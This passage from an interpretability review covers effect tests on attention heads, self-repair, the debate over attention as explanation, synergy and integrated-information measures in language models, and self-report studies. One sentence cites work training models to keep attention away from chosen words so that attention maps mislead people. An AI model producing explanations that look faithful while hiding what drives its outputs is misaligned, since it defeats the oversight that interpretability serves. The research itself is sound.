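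In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) ran both kinds of test on a related statistic, output entropy, which is the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities. For the response test, five models each read answers to the same 20 prompts, including its own. Every model had its lowest output entropy on its own answers, so the result can't be due to one model writing unusually predictable text. Output entropy responds to authorship, but not only to authorship, because memorised text lowers it too.

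In the effect test, researchers could read output entropy from a direction in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 70B, but pushing the hidden states along that direction hardly changed the entropy. Pushing them along a different direction, which tracked how surprising the latest token was, did change it. A researcher can therefore read a quantity accurately from a model's hidden states even when the direction used to read it has little effect on that quantity.

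### Why an effect test proves less than it seems to

Entropy is one number computed from many weights, so an intervention can change it in many ways. Putting a weight of 0.7 on any one of four tokens and 0.1 on each of the others gives the same entropy, but perhaps only one of those tokens contains the answer. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), the entropy of two heads in a small transformer fell as the model learned part of a task. When the researchers biased attention toward the correct pattern, a model that had made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps learned the task in under 1,000. The bias directed attention to the right tokens, so the result doesn't show that concentrated attention helps in general.

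An experiment on grammar separates the two explanations. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects. In sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", they forced these heads to attend only to "flower" or only to "bed". In both conditions, all the attention weight is on one token, so the heads' entropy at the verb is zero. Any difference in what the model predicts next must come from which token the heads attend to.

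Most edits also damage the model's performance more generally. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, edited the hidden states of four models to make them write about chosen topics. The edits often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. If flattening attention makes a model contradict itself, the same edit may also have harmed its grammar and recall, and many other damaging edits might have produced the same contradictions.

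Conversely, a model may hardly change when a researcher removes something important. In 2023, two groups found that later components can compensate for removed ones. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that this happens when single attention heads are removed, on ordinary text, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They measured each head's direct effect, which is how much its output alone raises the score of the correct next token, and then replaced that output with one from an unrelated text. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for 0.3. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

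Part of this repair is simple arithmetic. Before a model scores the possible next tokens, it divides the residual vector by a factor $S$ proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the division enlarges everything that remains. For a head with nothing after it except this step,

$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct},$$

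where $S'$ is the factor after the removal. Suppose the score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so shortening the vector by 2% hides more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of self-repair to this step. The figure is rough, since their calculation divides by the head's direct effect and not by the total repair. The mechanism is a particular problem for effect tests of the residual norm, because changing the norm can rescale every score.

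Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a score and later neurons subtract 0.7 in response, removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

Later work treats self-repair as part of a wider problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem overdetermination, which means that several pathways can each produce the same behaviour alone. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, write that when two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, but removing both has a large effect. Researchers should therefore edit likely substitutes together as well as separately.

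Redirecting several attention heads at once may still not change which noun a model treats as the subject. Timkey and Linzen scored a model's next-word preferences from 0, where it treats the other noun as the subject, to 1, where it treats the true subject as the subject. When they forced all four heads to attend to the wrong noun, the average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, still well above the halfway point. Information about the subject may reach the verb by other routes. Timkey and Linzen also suggest that the heads may have mattered more earlier in training.

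The same difficulties affect studies of integration that remove "synergistic" heads, and studies of self-modeling that inject states or steer models toward self-examination.

### Controls for an edit

Before interpreting a result, the researcher has to confirm that the edit changed the model as intended. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, biased attention toward articles, prepositions and punctuation, and measured a rise of 16% to 24% in the attention these tokens received. Predictions from GPT-2 and a small Llama model did not improve. Measuring the rise makes this null result more informative, but the edit may still have been too weak to matter. The average attention weight in the Llama model rose only from 0.0112 to 0.0139, and Dangal and Shakya measured the rise only for tokens five positions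 back, whereas they looked for benefits at 40 to 90 positions.

A random edit of equal size shows how much any disturbance would change behaviour. For hidden states, the size can be the distance between the original and edited vectors, divided by the length of the original. Random directions are a lenient control because they may miss everything the model uses. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction. A harder comparison is to add the difference between the hidden states of two unrelated texts, scaled to the same size.

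A researcher who edits attention heads can make the same edit to randomly chosen heads for comparison. Timkey and Linzen used 500 random sets of four heads. In 12.3% of their simulations, a random set had a larger effect than the subject-tracking heads on the choice between two test words, so this measure gave no good evidence that the subject-tracking heads were special. On a measure that used all possible next words, the figure was 3.5%, below their 5% threshold.

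Matching the heads by layer would have made their control stronger. The subject-tracking heads are in layers 2, 3, 4 and 6 of a 12-layer model, but the random heads came from the whole network. An early edit passes through more layers, which can amplify or counteract it. Layers also differ in how large an edit they allow. Dangal and Shakya found that average attention entropy in OPT-1.3B falls from 3.91 nats in layer 1 to 0.79 in layer 23, so an edit can easily lower the average by 1 nat in layer 1 but cannot do so in layer 23.

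A control edit can also reproduce a side effect of the edit being tested. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) edits neurons to make a chosen language the model's default. The edit also lowered next-token entropy by 0.19, so the researchers tuned a control edit to lower it by the same amount. The original edit scored 0.78 on their measure of default language and the control scored 0.32, so the drop in entropy can't account for the whole effect.

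Finally, researchers should name an unrelated task that they expect the edit to affect very little. If flattening some heads makes a model less certain which passage is relevant, its accuracy on questions about passages should fall much more than its accuracy on arithmetic problems with nothing to look up. The two tasks should be about equally hard, because accuracy on a very easy task might stay high after almost any damage to the model.

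### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have already argued at length about what one convenient internal quantity, the attention weight, means. Attention weights are easy to display as a heat map over a text, and by the late 2010s many papers presented the highlighted words as the reason for a model's decision. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this claim on models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, an older design that reads words in order.

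They first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: how much the output changes when the word is altered slightly, and how much it changes when the word is removed. Attention agreed only weakly with either. Its average rank correlation with the first measure was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and the answer.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping everything else fixed. In one negative film review, the network attended strongly to "waste", but they found weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling that review's weights typically changed the output by 0.006. For many texts in every dataset, they could find very different weights that left the output almost unchanged. Exceptions included medical notes that led the network to predict diabetes. A few words in these notes were decisive,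 and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the argument based on altered attention weights. A trained network computes its weights, whereas Jain and Wallace had set new ones directly for each text, so they had not shown that any network would produce them. An output with two possible answers is a single number, and many different weightings of the words in a 179-word review can produce the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the original one false.

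In their own tests, they first replaced learned attention with equal weights. This barely reduced performance on two news datasets (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one), so they couldn't use those datasets to settle the question. They then trained whole networks to match the original predictions while attending to different words. This worked, although the weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. Last, they gave the different sets of weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. The table shows that network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

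| Dataset | Equal weights | Original attention | Attention trained to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes notes | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia notes | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film review sentences | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four datasets, and the alternatives were much worse on three, so the original weights contain information about which words matter for the task. This is not evidence that the first network relied on those words, and Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their results should worry anyone looking for one true explanation of a decision.

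*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) showed that researchers can train a model to keep attention away from specified words, and that people find the resulting attention maps believable.

Later work produced more agreement on how to test such claims than on whether they are true. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that the debate neither proved nor disproved that attention is interpretable. According to Kadem and Zheng, researchers did come to accept that a heat map can be plausible to people without being faithful to what the model does, and that a claim about what drives behaviour needs to be tested with an intervention. Tests that removed heads supported this, since the heads with the highest attention weights were not always the most important. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) reports that attention weights are still widely used for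 debugging, which is reasonable if people treat them as a source of hypotheses.

Interpretations of attention entropy have weaker support than interpretations of heat maps because entropy, unlike a heat map, doesn't show which words receive attention. When Jain and Wallace shuffled a text's attention weights, the entropy stayed the same, so it can't explain the cases in which shuffling changed the prediction.

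### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

The position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about models using Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one. The paper's main example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Evidence | Question | What it supports | What it leaves open |
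|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations differ when the model refuses? | Researchers can predict refusal from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | This edit changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the edit works on new kinds of request |
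| Counterfactual | What change would have made the model refuse this particular request? | What would have happened in that run | Other requests |

For attention entropy, an AUROC is evidence of association, flattening a head's attention is an intervention, and "it got this answer wrong because its attention was scattered" is a counterfactual claim. Response tests and effect tests are both interventions, so the level alone doesn't distinguish them. Joshi and colleagues also ask researchers to state the exact quantity they are estimating, which does distinguish them.

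An edit that produces a behaviour shows one sufficient way to produce it. It doesn't show that the model normally produces the behaviour this way, or that the behaviour would disappear if this mechanism were removed. For example, a direction in the hidden state that makes a model more polite can be used to control politeness, but the model may not use that direction to represent politeness.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That count depends on how verbs such as "encodes" are interpreted, and the study doesn't conclude that the findings themselves are unreliable. Some papers are already careful. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), for instance, compares attention entropy between early and late rounds of a game and states that its comparisons do not test causal effects.

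Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for edits to specified activations. A researcher can run a model twice on the same prompt, with the same random choices, and change only one head, whereas nobody can give the same patient both a drug and a placebo at the same moment. Counterfactual claims about constructs are harder to verify, because nobody knows which edit would make a model less uncertain without changing anything else about it.

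### When prediction is enough

A statistic can be useful without any causal role. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) predicts wrong answers from how widely a model's heads spread their attention. Its score is the average of $1-\sum_j a_{t,j}^2$ over tokens and heads. This quantity is 0 when all the weight is on one token and approaches 1 as the weight spreads. Over five models and five sets of questions, the score had an average AUROC of 0.736 without any training, compared with 0.685 for the best of six other untrained scores. The method adds less than 1% overhead to running the model.

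Length distorts this formula less than it distorts ordinary entropy. An attention head that puts half its weight on one token and spreads the rest evenly scores 0.73 over 16 tokens and 0.75 over 1,024. But none of the nine comparison methods was answer length, so it is unclear how much information the score adds beyond a token count.

Ostmeier and colleagues propose that the score works because training has "settled" the attention patterns behind correct answers, making them more concentrated. They tested this theory on 1,000 trivia questions at five stages of a model's training. For the questions whose correct answers had gained the most probability, attention became more concentrated. For those whose correct answers had lost the most, it changed about as much as for the rest, although the theory might predict that it would become less concentrated. Even if the theory is wrong, the score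 would still predict errors.

Nanda and others defend this practical approach more generally, arguing that interpretability should aim for success on well-chosen tasks, whether or not it explains the model. Joshi and colleagues discuss this argument and reply that success on one task carries over to another only if the evidence rules out explanations that would work on the first and fail on the second. Ostmeier and colleagues trained a classifier on the separate heads, and its success did not carry over well. It scored 0.867 on the kind of question it was trained on but 0.131 lower on other kinds, which was no better than the untrained average.

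Prediction is enough for deciding which answers a person should check first, if the new questions resemble the tested ones and someone keeps measuring the error rate. It isn't enough for explaining an answer, choosing what to edit, or designing a training reward. A model rewarded for concentrated attention can concentrate it on any token, including the attention sink, and the AUROC measured before training may no longer hold.

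## Worked case: measures of integration

"Integrated" can mean that a system's parts share the same information, or that together they provide information that no part provides alone. A statistic that measures the first property can rank two models in the opposite order to a statistic that measures the second.

### Redundancy and synergy

Suppose two attention heads each hold one bit, and a question has a one-bit answer, yes or no. If each head holds a copy of the answer, either head alone determines it, so the heads have 1 bit of redundancy. Now suppose the heads hold independent random bits, and the answer is "yes" only when the bits differ, a rule called exclusive-or. Neither head alone gives any information about the answer, but together they determine it, so they have 1 bit of synergy.

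If we write the bits as +1 and −1 and compare the heads over many texts, their cosine similarity is 1 in the first system, where they hold copies of the same bit, and about 0 in the second, where they hold independent bits. A low cosine isn't evidence of synergy either, because two heads that are unrelated to each other and to the answer also score about 0.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, call the two meanings "integration-as-oneness" and "integration-as-cooperation". Both quantities come from partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010. It splits the information that two sources give about a target $Y$ into redundancy, synergy and a unique part for each source:

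$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Un}_1+\mathrm{Un}_2+\mathrm{Syn},$$

$$I(X_1;Y)=\mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Un}_1,\qquad I(X_2;Y)=\mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Un}_2.$$

Researchers can estimate the three quantities on the left from data, but the right-hand sides contain four unknowns, so solving for them requires one more equation. A common choice, the minimum rule, sets redundancy to the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$.

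Different rules can give different amounts of synergy for the same system. Suppose the answer is "yes" only if two independent bits are both 1. Together the bits give 0.81 bits of information about the answer, and each alone gives 0.31. Under the minimum rule, redundancy is 0.31 and synergy is 0.50. Riedl and Rosas work through a stricter definition, which counts only what someone could disclose about the answer without revealing anything about either bit, and get a synergy of 0.31.

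### The synergistic-core study

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measured synergy between attention heads in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They gave each model 60 short prompts, ranging from correcting "He go to school every day" to inventing a sport for Mars, and had it write 100 tokens in reply to each. At every token, they recorded the length (L2 norm) of each head's output, which produced a series of 100 numbers per head for each reply. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many small networks, they recorded the norms of those networks' outputs instead.

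For each pair of heads, the team estimated how much the two norms at one token reveal about the two norms at the next:

$$I(X^1_t,X^2_t;\;X^1_{t+1},X^2_{t+1}).$$

They split this quantity into 16 components, using the method that had explained why measures of integrated information disagree, and kept two of them. Persistent synergy is information available only from the two heads together, at both the current token and the next. Persistent redundancy is information that each head carries separately at both tokens.

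For each head, the team then averaged each component over all the pairs that include it. They ranked the heads from lowest to highest by synergy and again by redundancy, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. In a model with 1,000 heads, a head that ranks 900th for synergy and 200th for redundancy scores 700.

Heads in the middle layers scored highest in every model family, and those in the early and late layers scored lowest. DeepSeek's expert networks followed the same pattern. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle region a "synergistic core" and compare it with earlier findings from human brain scans, where redundancy dominates in sensory and motor areas and synergy in areas linked to complex thought. They also treated the heads as a network, with links weighted by the pairwise values. As in the brain, the synergy network had higher global efficiency, meaning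 shorter paths between heads, and the redundancy network divided more clearly into clusters.

These scores are relative. Every model has a top-ranked head, even if the model contains very little synergy, and the team rescaled each model's layer curve to run from 0 to 1 to compare models of different sizes. The curves therefore show where synergy ranks highest within a model, but not whether one model is more integrated than another.

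### Evidence from training and from damage

The pattern could result from the architecture alone, so the team repeated the analysis on Pythia-1B, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training. The ranks looked random at the earliest steps, and the middle-layer peak formed gradually. This is better evidence than most activation statistics have, because it shows that an almost untrained network lacks the pattern and shows when the pattern appears. The result doesn't yet support the team's suggestion that the core may be a marker of intelligence, since attention sinks and induction heads also form during training.

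The team also damaged the models in two ways. In the first test, they switched off heads one at a time, either from most to least synergistic or in random order. After each step, they compared the damaged model's next-token probabilities with those of the intact model. They fed both versions text that the intact model had written, so that early differences could not accumulate. In all four models, starting with the most synergistic heads changed the probabilities more than random order did.

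In the second test, the researchers added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic heads and least when it was in the most redundant ones. The theory predicts this, because losing one copy of the information matters little when another remains.

These tests give good evidence that the ranking picks out heads that matter. But synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, and the paper does not mention matching the random heads by layer, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between the middle layers and the network as a whole. Comparing the most and least synergistic heads within each layer would control for this.

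A second explanation is that a head can matter without being synergistic. A head that holds the only copy of some information is just as hard to replace as a head that holds one input to an exclusive-or. The table shows how many bits of the answer are lost in three simple systems. In the second system, each head holds one of the answer's two bits.

| What the two heads hold | Remove the first | Remove the second | Remove both |
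|---|---|---|---|
| The same bit (redundancy) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Different bits of the answer (unique information) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The two inputs to an exclusive-or (synergy) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing one head at a time distinguishes redundancy from unique information and synergy, but it can't distinguish those two from each other. To do that, a researcher would have to remove each head of a pair separately and then both together. In a real model, self-repair would complicate the comparison.

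Other researchers have removed middle layers from some models with little loss, which seems to conflict with these results. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reply that the tasks in those studies may not have required integration. This is plausible, but it adjusts the theory to fit an awkward result, and Cronbach and Meehl would ask for new data to support the adjustment. The 60 prompts could be used to test the reply. If it is right, removing the core should disturb answers to the reasoning prompts much more than corrections of "He go to school every day".

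### Training only the synergistic heads

One experiment tested whether training synergistic heads improves a model more than training other heads. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning on MATH problems, updating only the most synergistic half of the heads, the most redundant half, or a random half, with five runs of each. Training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy, with an effect size (Hedges' g) of about 1.4 over the random half and 5.0 over the redundant half. Under supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate worked solutions, the three groups did not differ significantly.

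Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs, with a correction for small samples. It therefore measures how consistent an advantage is, not how many more problems the model solves. If the typical spread is 0.2 percentage points, a g of 5.0 is an advantage of about one point. With five runs per group, the estimates of g are also very uncertain. A rough 95% interval is about 0 to 2.8 for the comparison with random heads and 2.5 to 7.5 for the comparison with redundant heads.

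The larger figure mostly reflects how little the redundant heads gained. If the spread was similar in all three groups, random heads beat redundant heads by about 3.6, more than twice the synergistic heads' advantage over random heads. Each run's result was also its best score from six checkpoints on the benchmark used for the comparison. This raises every group's average, but most for the group whose scores fluctuate most.

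Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain the difference between training methods by saying that reinforcement learning promotes generalisation and supervised fine-tuning promotes memorisation. However, the supervised runs used a different dataset, OpenMathInstruct-2, so the difference could also come from the data. The reinforcement-learning experiment drew its training and test problems from the same collection, so it is a limited test of generalisation. As in the damage tests, training a random half of the middle-layer heads might have worked equally well.

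Even with these limits, few activation statistics have passed a test like this, in which the team used the ranking to decide where to train and the model improved more.

### What the norms leave out

The team concedes that the norm is a simplification that cannot capture everything in a head's output. In the exclusive-or example, suppose each head represents its bit by adding a vector $v$ or $-v$ to the residual stream. Its output has the same norm either way, so a decomposition of the norms yields zero information, even though the heads have 1 bit of synergy about the answer.

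The study also differs from the example in measuring information about the heads' own norms at the next token, not about an answer. Riedl and Rosas say that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries "synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes". The heads' norms are not such an outcome, so the measure's link to useful integration depends on the damage and training experiments.

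Norms can also change with position, and the paper doesn't mention removing such trends. Suppose a prompt has 15 tokens, the reply has 100, and a head attends evenly to every visible token. Over the reply, the number of visible tokens rises from 16 to 115. If the vectors being averaged are unrelated, a simplifying assumption that Muhtar and colleagues used, the head's output shrinks to about 37% of its initial length. The norms of any two such heads therefore fall together, whatever the text is about.

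The choice of redundancy rule makes trends harder to interpret. Suppose two unrelated heads each hold a random bit and keep it until the next token. No information passes between them, so we would expect 2 bits of unique information and no synergy. But each head provides 1 bit about the pair's next state, so the minimum rule gives 1 bit of redundancy and, because the total must be 2 bits, 1 bit of synergy. The formula in the study's methods section takes the minimum separately for each possible outcome, whereas Riedl and Rosas describe the study as using the plain minimum. Both versions give the same result here.

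The 16-part decomposition can exaggerate the problem. Under the plain minimum rule, it gives these two unrelated heads 2 bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy, with negative values in other components to balance the total. This calculation is inferred from the formulas, not taken from the study. It implies that a head could rank as highly synergistic simply because its norm changes slowly and is largely unrelated to other heads' norms. Such a head might well do something that no other head does, which would also explain why removing it is harmful.

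A researcher can test this explanation by pairing values from different texts, the same remedy used for series that drift together. If the middle layers still rank highest when the researcher pairs each head's norms with another head's norms from a different reply, the pattern isn't evidence of integration. If they no longer rank highest, the case for synergy becomes much stronger.

### Related work on attention heads

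Riedl and Rosas use the synergistic-core study as one of their main examples and accept its conclusions. Rosas is an author of both papers, so this is not independent support. Their guidelines for future work are useful, though, because they recommend several checks that bear directly on the study:

- comparing the estimate with a null model that preserves the way each series predicts itself
- repeating the analysis with a redundancy rule from a different family
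- trying at least one other time lag
- correcting for small samples, which tend to inflate estimates of synergy

The last check matters because each 100-token reply contains only 99 pairs of successive tokens. Riedl and Rosas also point out that a pairwise analysis can't detect synergy among three or more heads. For example, if an answer depends on whether an odd number of three bits are 1, no two of them give any information about it.

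*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) examines groups of three heads in BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama. For 500 mathematics problems, Bouchaffra recorded which token each head attended to most at each position and treated the resulting sequence as a single symbol. Every group of three had a negative score, which the paper interprets as redundancy, the opposite of synergy.

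However, the estimates appear to have reached the maximum possible with 500 problems. Nearly all the pairs of heads in BERT's first layer share 6.215 nats of information, which is the natural logarithm of 500. If a head produces a different sequence for each problem, its estimated entropy is ln 500 whatever it attends to. The joint entropy of any pair of such heads is also ln 500, so the formula gives the maximum shared information even if the heads are unrelated. For the same reason, any group of three such heads scores about −6.2. The published example from GPT-2 scores −5.4. These results are therefore poor evidence against synergy.

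Bouchaffra's work also includes an importance score, which adds a head's entropy to half the information it shares with each of the other heads. In TinyLlama, the highest-scoring heads were in layers 8 to 16 of 22. So a score that rewards shared information and a ranking that penalises redundancy both favour the middle of the network. The two studies may agree that middle-layer heads are important without agreeing on why.

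### Integrated information theory and language models

Integrated information theory makes a much stronger claim about integration. It starts from properties that every conscious experience supposedly has, such as being unified, and infers what a physical system must be like to have experiences. In the theory, a system's amount of consciousness is a quantity called Φ, which depends on how far the system's effects on itself exceed those of its parts. Many of the theory's supporters conclude from the architecture alone that language models are not conscious, because information flows through the layers in one direction. Some researchers have tried to measure Φ, or something like it, from the models' activity.

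Li (2025), in *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?*, used people's answers to tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or intend, that human raters had already scored. Li fed the questions and answers to four models (two Llama 3.1 models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B) and combined the hidden states so that each token of an answer became a weighted average of the question's vectors. Li then reduced each vector to four numbers and replaced each number with 1 if it was above average and 0 otherwise, which left 16 possible states. Finally, Li counted how often each state followed each of the 16 to build the table of transition probabilities that the theory requires.

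Li set three conditions for reporting a sign of consciousness:

- Φ had to be higher for better answers on more than 80% of the questions in a test.
- The difference between scores had to be statistically significant.
- Φ and related measures had to predict the scores better than a comparison measure that has nothing to do with consciousness.

The comparison measure used the first and last of the same four-number vectors, plus their product and difference. No case met all three conditions in the main analysis, where Li varied the order in which answers were joined. A few cases from Llama 3.1 8B met the first two, but the comparison measure generally predicted the scores better than Φ did.

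The comparison measure is the best part of the design. Without it, Li could have presented those few cases as evidence of integration. The measure consists of 16 numbers and Φ is only one, but Li also tested 16-number versions of Φ, so that difference alone does not explain why Φ did worse.

Li does report that some cases from Mixtral's last layer met all three conditions in a second analysis, which shuffled the dimensions of the hidden states. Li calls these cases a tentative indication of consciousness. But if the same shuffle applies to every token, it only reorders the dimensions. The method that reduces the vectors to four numbers finds the same patterns in any order, so the shuffle should change almost nothing. The new results may come from the random choice of which answers to join. Li also examined 13 layers in each of four models, with four two-score tests and two versions of the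 theory, which makes 416 combinations before counting other variations.

The null result has limits too. Three of the tests had only 12 to 19 usable questions. Single answers were too short to analyse, so Li joined several together and used other language models to write additional versions. The final series were roughly 50 to 1,000 tokens long, but the transition table has 256 cells, so even 1,000 tokens supply only about four transitions per cell on average.

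Even a positive result would have been hard to interpret. The people who wrote the answers were all conscious, including those who misunderstood a hint, so a measure could separate good answers from bad ones without measuring consciousness. Li accepts that meeting all three conditions would not show that the hidden states are conscious.

### Proxies based on removing a head or rewarding a score

Shin, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Why large language models cannot possess consciousness*, used a simpler proxy. Φ compares a whole system with a divided version, so they removed one attention head from GPT-2 small and measured the change in perplexity on five sentences. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text less well.

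| Sentence | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient presented with signs of acute stroke | 88.18 | 84.81 | −3.8% |
| Artificial intelligence is transforming modern medicine | 90.02 | 84.32 | −6.3% |
| She opened the door and saw something unexpected | 28.41 | 27.57 | −3.0% |
| Neural networks are inspired by the human brain | 31.15 | 32.02 | +2.8% |
| Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text | 136.93 | 148.22 | +8.2% |

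Shin and colleagues interpret the small changes as evidence that the model is decomposable, and the rise in the last row as a local contribution that doesn't imply integration. Neither a small change nor a large one would therefore count against their conclusion. The rise they call significant is proportionally only slightly larger than the fall in the second row, which they attribute to redundancy.

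The experiment tested only one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, on five sentences. The larger problem is that resilience to damage doesn't show that a system lacks integration, because two parts can interact strongly while a third duplicates some of their work. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that a head may not be a self-contained mechanism in the theory's sense, but they still conclude that the model's Φ is negligible.

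A third group, Akbari, Sameti and colleagues, trained models to increase a score derived from the theory (*Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, 2026). They adapted Li's procedure to produce a reward for each response. Rewarding Φ itself gave poor results, so they rewarded "intrinsic information" instead. This measure covers only one of the theory's requirements and is high when each state reliably leads to the next. With careful tuning, the trained model's answers were up to 31% shorter and about as accurate as before.

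Akbari and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to an increase in intrinsic information and "system-level consciousness". But the way they estimate the reward may itself favor short answers. They build each transition table from a single response, and in a short response many states occur only once. Such a state has only one recorded successor, so that transition gets an estimated probability of 1, however unpredictable the process is. Comparing scores for long and short extracts of the same response would show how much of the reward depends on length. The training may still be a useful way to save tokens.

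### Why recorded activations do not give Φ

Φ depends on what a system would do from every possible state, with all states weighted equally. A recording contains only the states that occurred, weighted by how often they occurred. If two units rise and fall together in a recording, one may be driving the other, or the input text may be driving both. To find out which, a researcher would have to set one unit's value and see whether the other changes.

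The structure of a transformer makes shared causes likely. A head in a late layer can affect an earlier layer at the next token only through the token the model outputs. If the late head's norm predicts the early head's next norm, both heads may be responding to the same passage.

The theory's formulas also assume that the next state depends only on the present one. A language model violates this assumption if "state" means the hidden state at one token, because attention uses stored vectors from all earlier tokens. Reducing each hidden state to four binary numbers discards even more of the information that determines the next state. Li searched for series that did not significantly violate the assumption, but short series often pass such a test because they contain too little data to detect a violation.

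Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, argue that this problem affects real physical systems, including brains. The theory requires researchers to consider every way of dividing a system into units, states and time steps, and to use the one that gives the most integrated information. For some divisions, the next state depends on earlier states as well as the present one, and the formulas then have no unique answer. Barrett and colleagues conclude that nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system. Language models add another difficulty, because the theory is about physical matter, while hidden states are numbers in a program that can run on many kinds of hardware.

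For these reasons, Barrett and colleagues describe existing measures as proxies for Φ rather than approximations. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's because physicists can calculate both and put a limit on the difference. Gross domestic product is a proxy for the standard of living, since no formula connects the two. Calling a number computed from hidden states "estimated Φ" wrongly suggests that it approximates Φ.

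A proxy can still be valuable if researchers validate it separately. The perturbational complexity index measures how varied the brain's electrical response is after a magnetic pulse. It is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than when people are awake, and doctors have used it to assess patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues note that these results are also compatible with other theories of consciousness. But researchers could test the index on people whose condition they already knew, whereas nobody has two language models known to differ in consciousness.

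## Worked case: measures of self-modeling

A model that represents its own internal state might be able to report on it. Researchers usually test this either by checking whether the model's descriptions of its processing correlate with an activation statistic, or by changing its internal state and asking the model what changed. Dadfar took the first approach, with more controls than most studies of activation statistics include.

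### A thousand observations of one question

Dadfar had the models examine what happens when they process the question "What are you?" and write all thousand observations, or "pulls", in one response. The prompt doesn't explain what a pull is, and it contains none of the words that Dadfar later counted. It invites the model to invent words for anything it finds and allows it to report nothing. Dadfar reasons that a model asked a single question gives a trained answer, but that it runs out of trained answers long before the thousandth observation. In one run, Llama 3.1 70B began by naming a short pause "Cerebral Hiccup" and ended with the single word "silence".

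The main analysis covers 50 runs each of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5-32B. Dadfar recorded the residual vector at one early layer for every token the model wrote, and computed statistics for each run, mostly from the vectors' norms. Dadfar also grouped words into families, such as a "loop" family that includes "recursive", "circular" and "iteration", and correlated the number of words from a family in each run with a statistic for that run. For comparison, the models wrote 25 texts per family on outside subjects that call for the same words, such as roller coasters and knitting for "loop".

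| Model and word family | Statistic | Correlation in self-examination (50 runs) | Correlation in descriptions (25 texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, "loop" | Lag-1 autocorrelation of norms | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Llama, "surge" | Largest norm | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Qwen, "mirror" | Strength of slow rises and falls in the norm | 0.62 | −0.09 |
| Qwen, "expand" | Strength of slow rises and falls in the norm | 0.58 | −0.14 |
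| Qwen, "resonance" | Largest norm | 0.54 | 0.16 |

Dadfar concludes that "loop", "mirror", "expand" and "resonance" track internal activity only when the model is examining itself. The descriptive texts contained about nine times as many "loop" words as the self-examinations, so a shortage of such words can't explain the missing correlation in the descriptive texts. "Surge" failed this comparison, so Dadfar treats its correlation as a general effect of writing about intense things.

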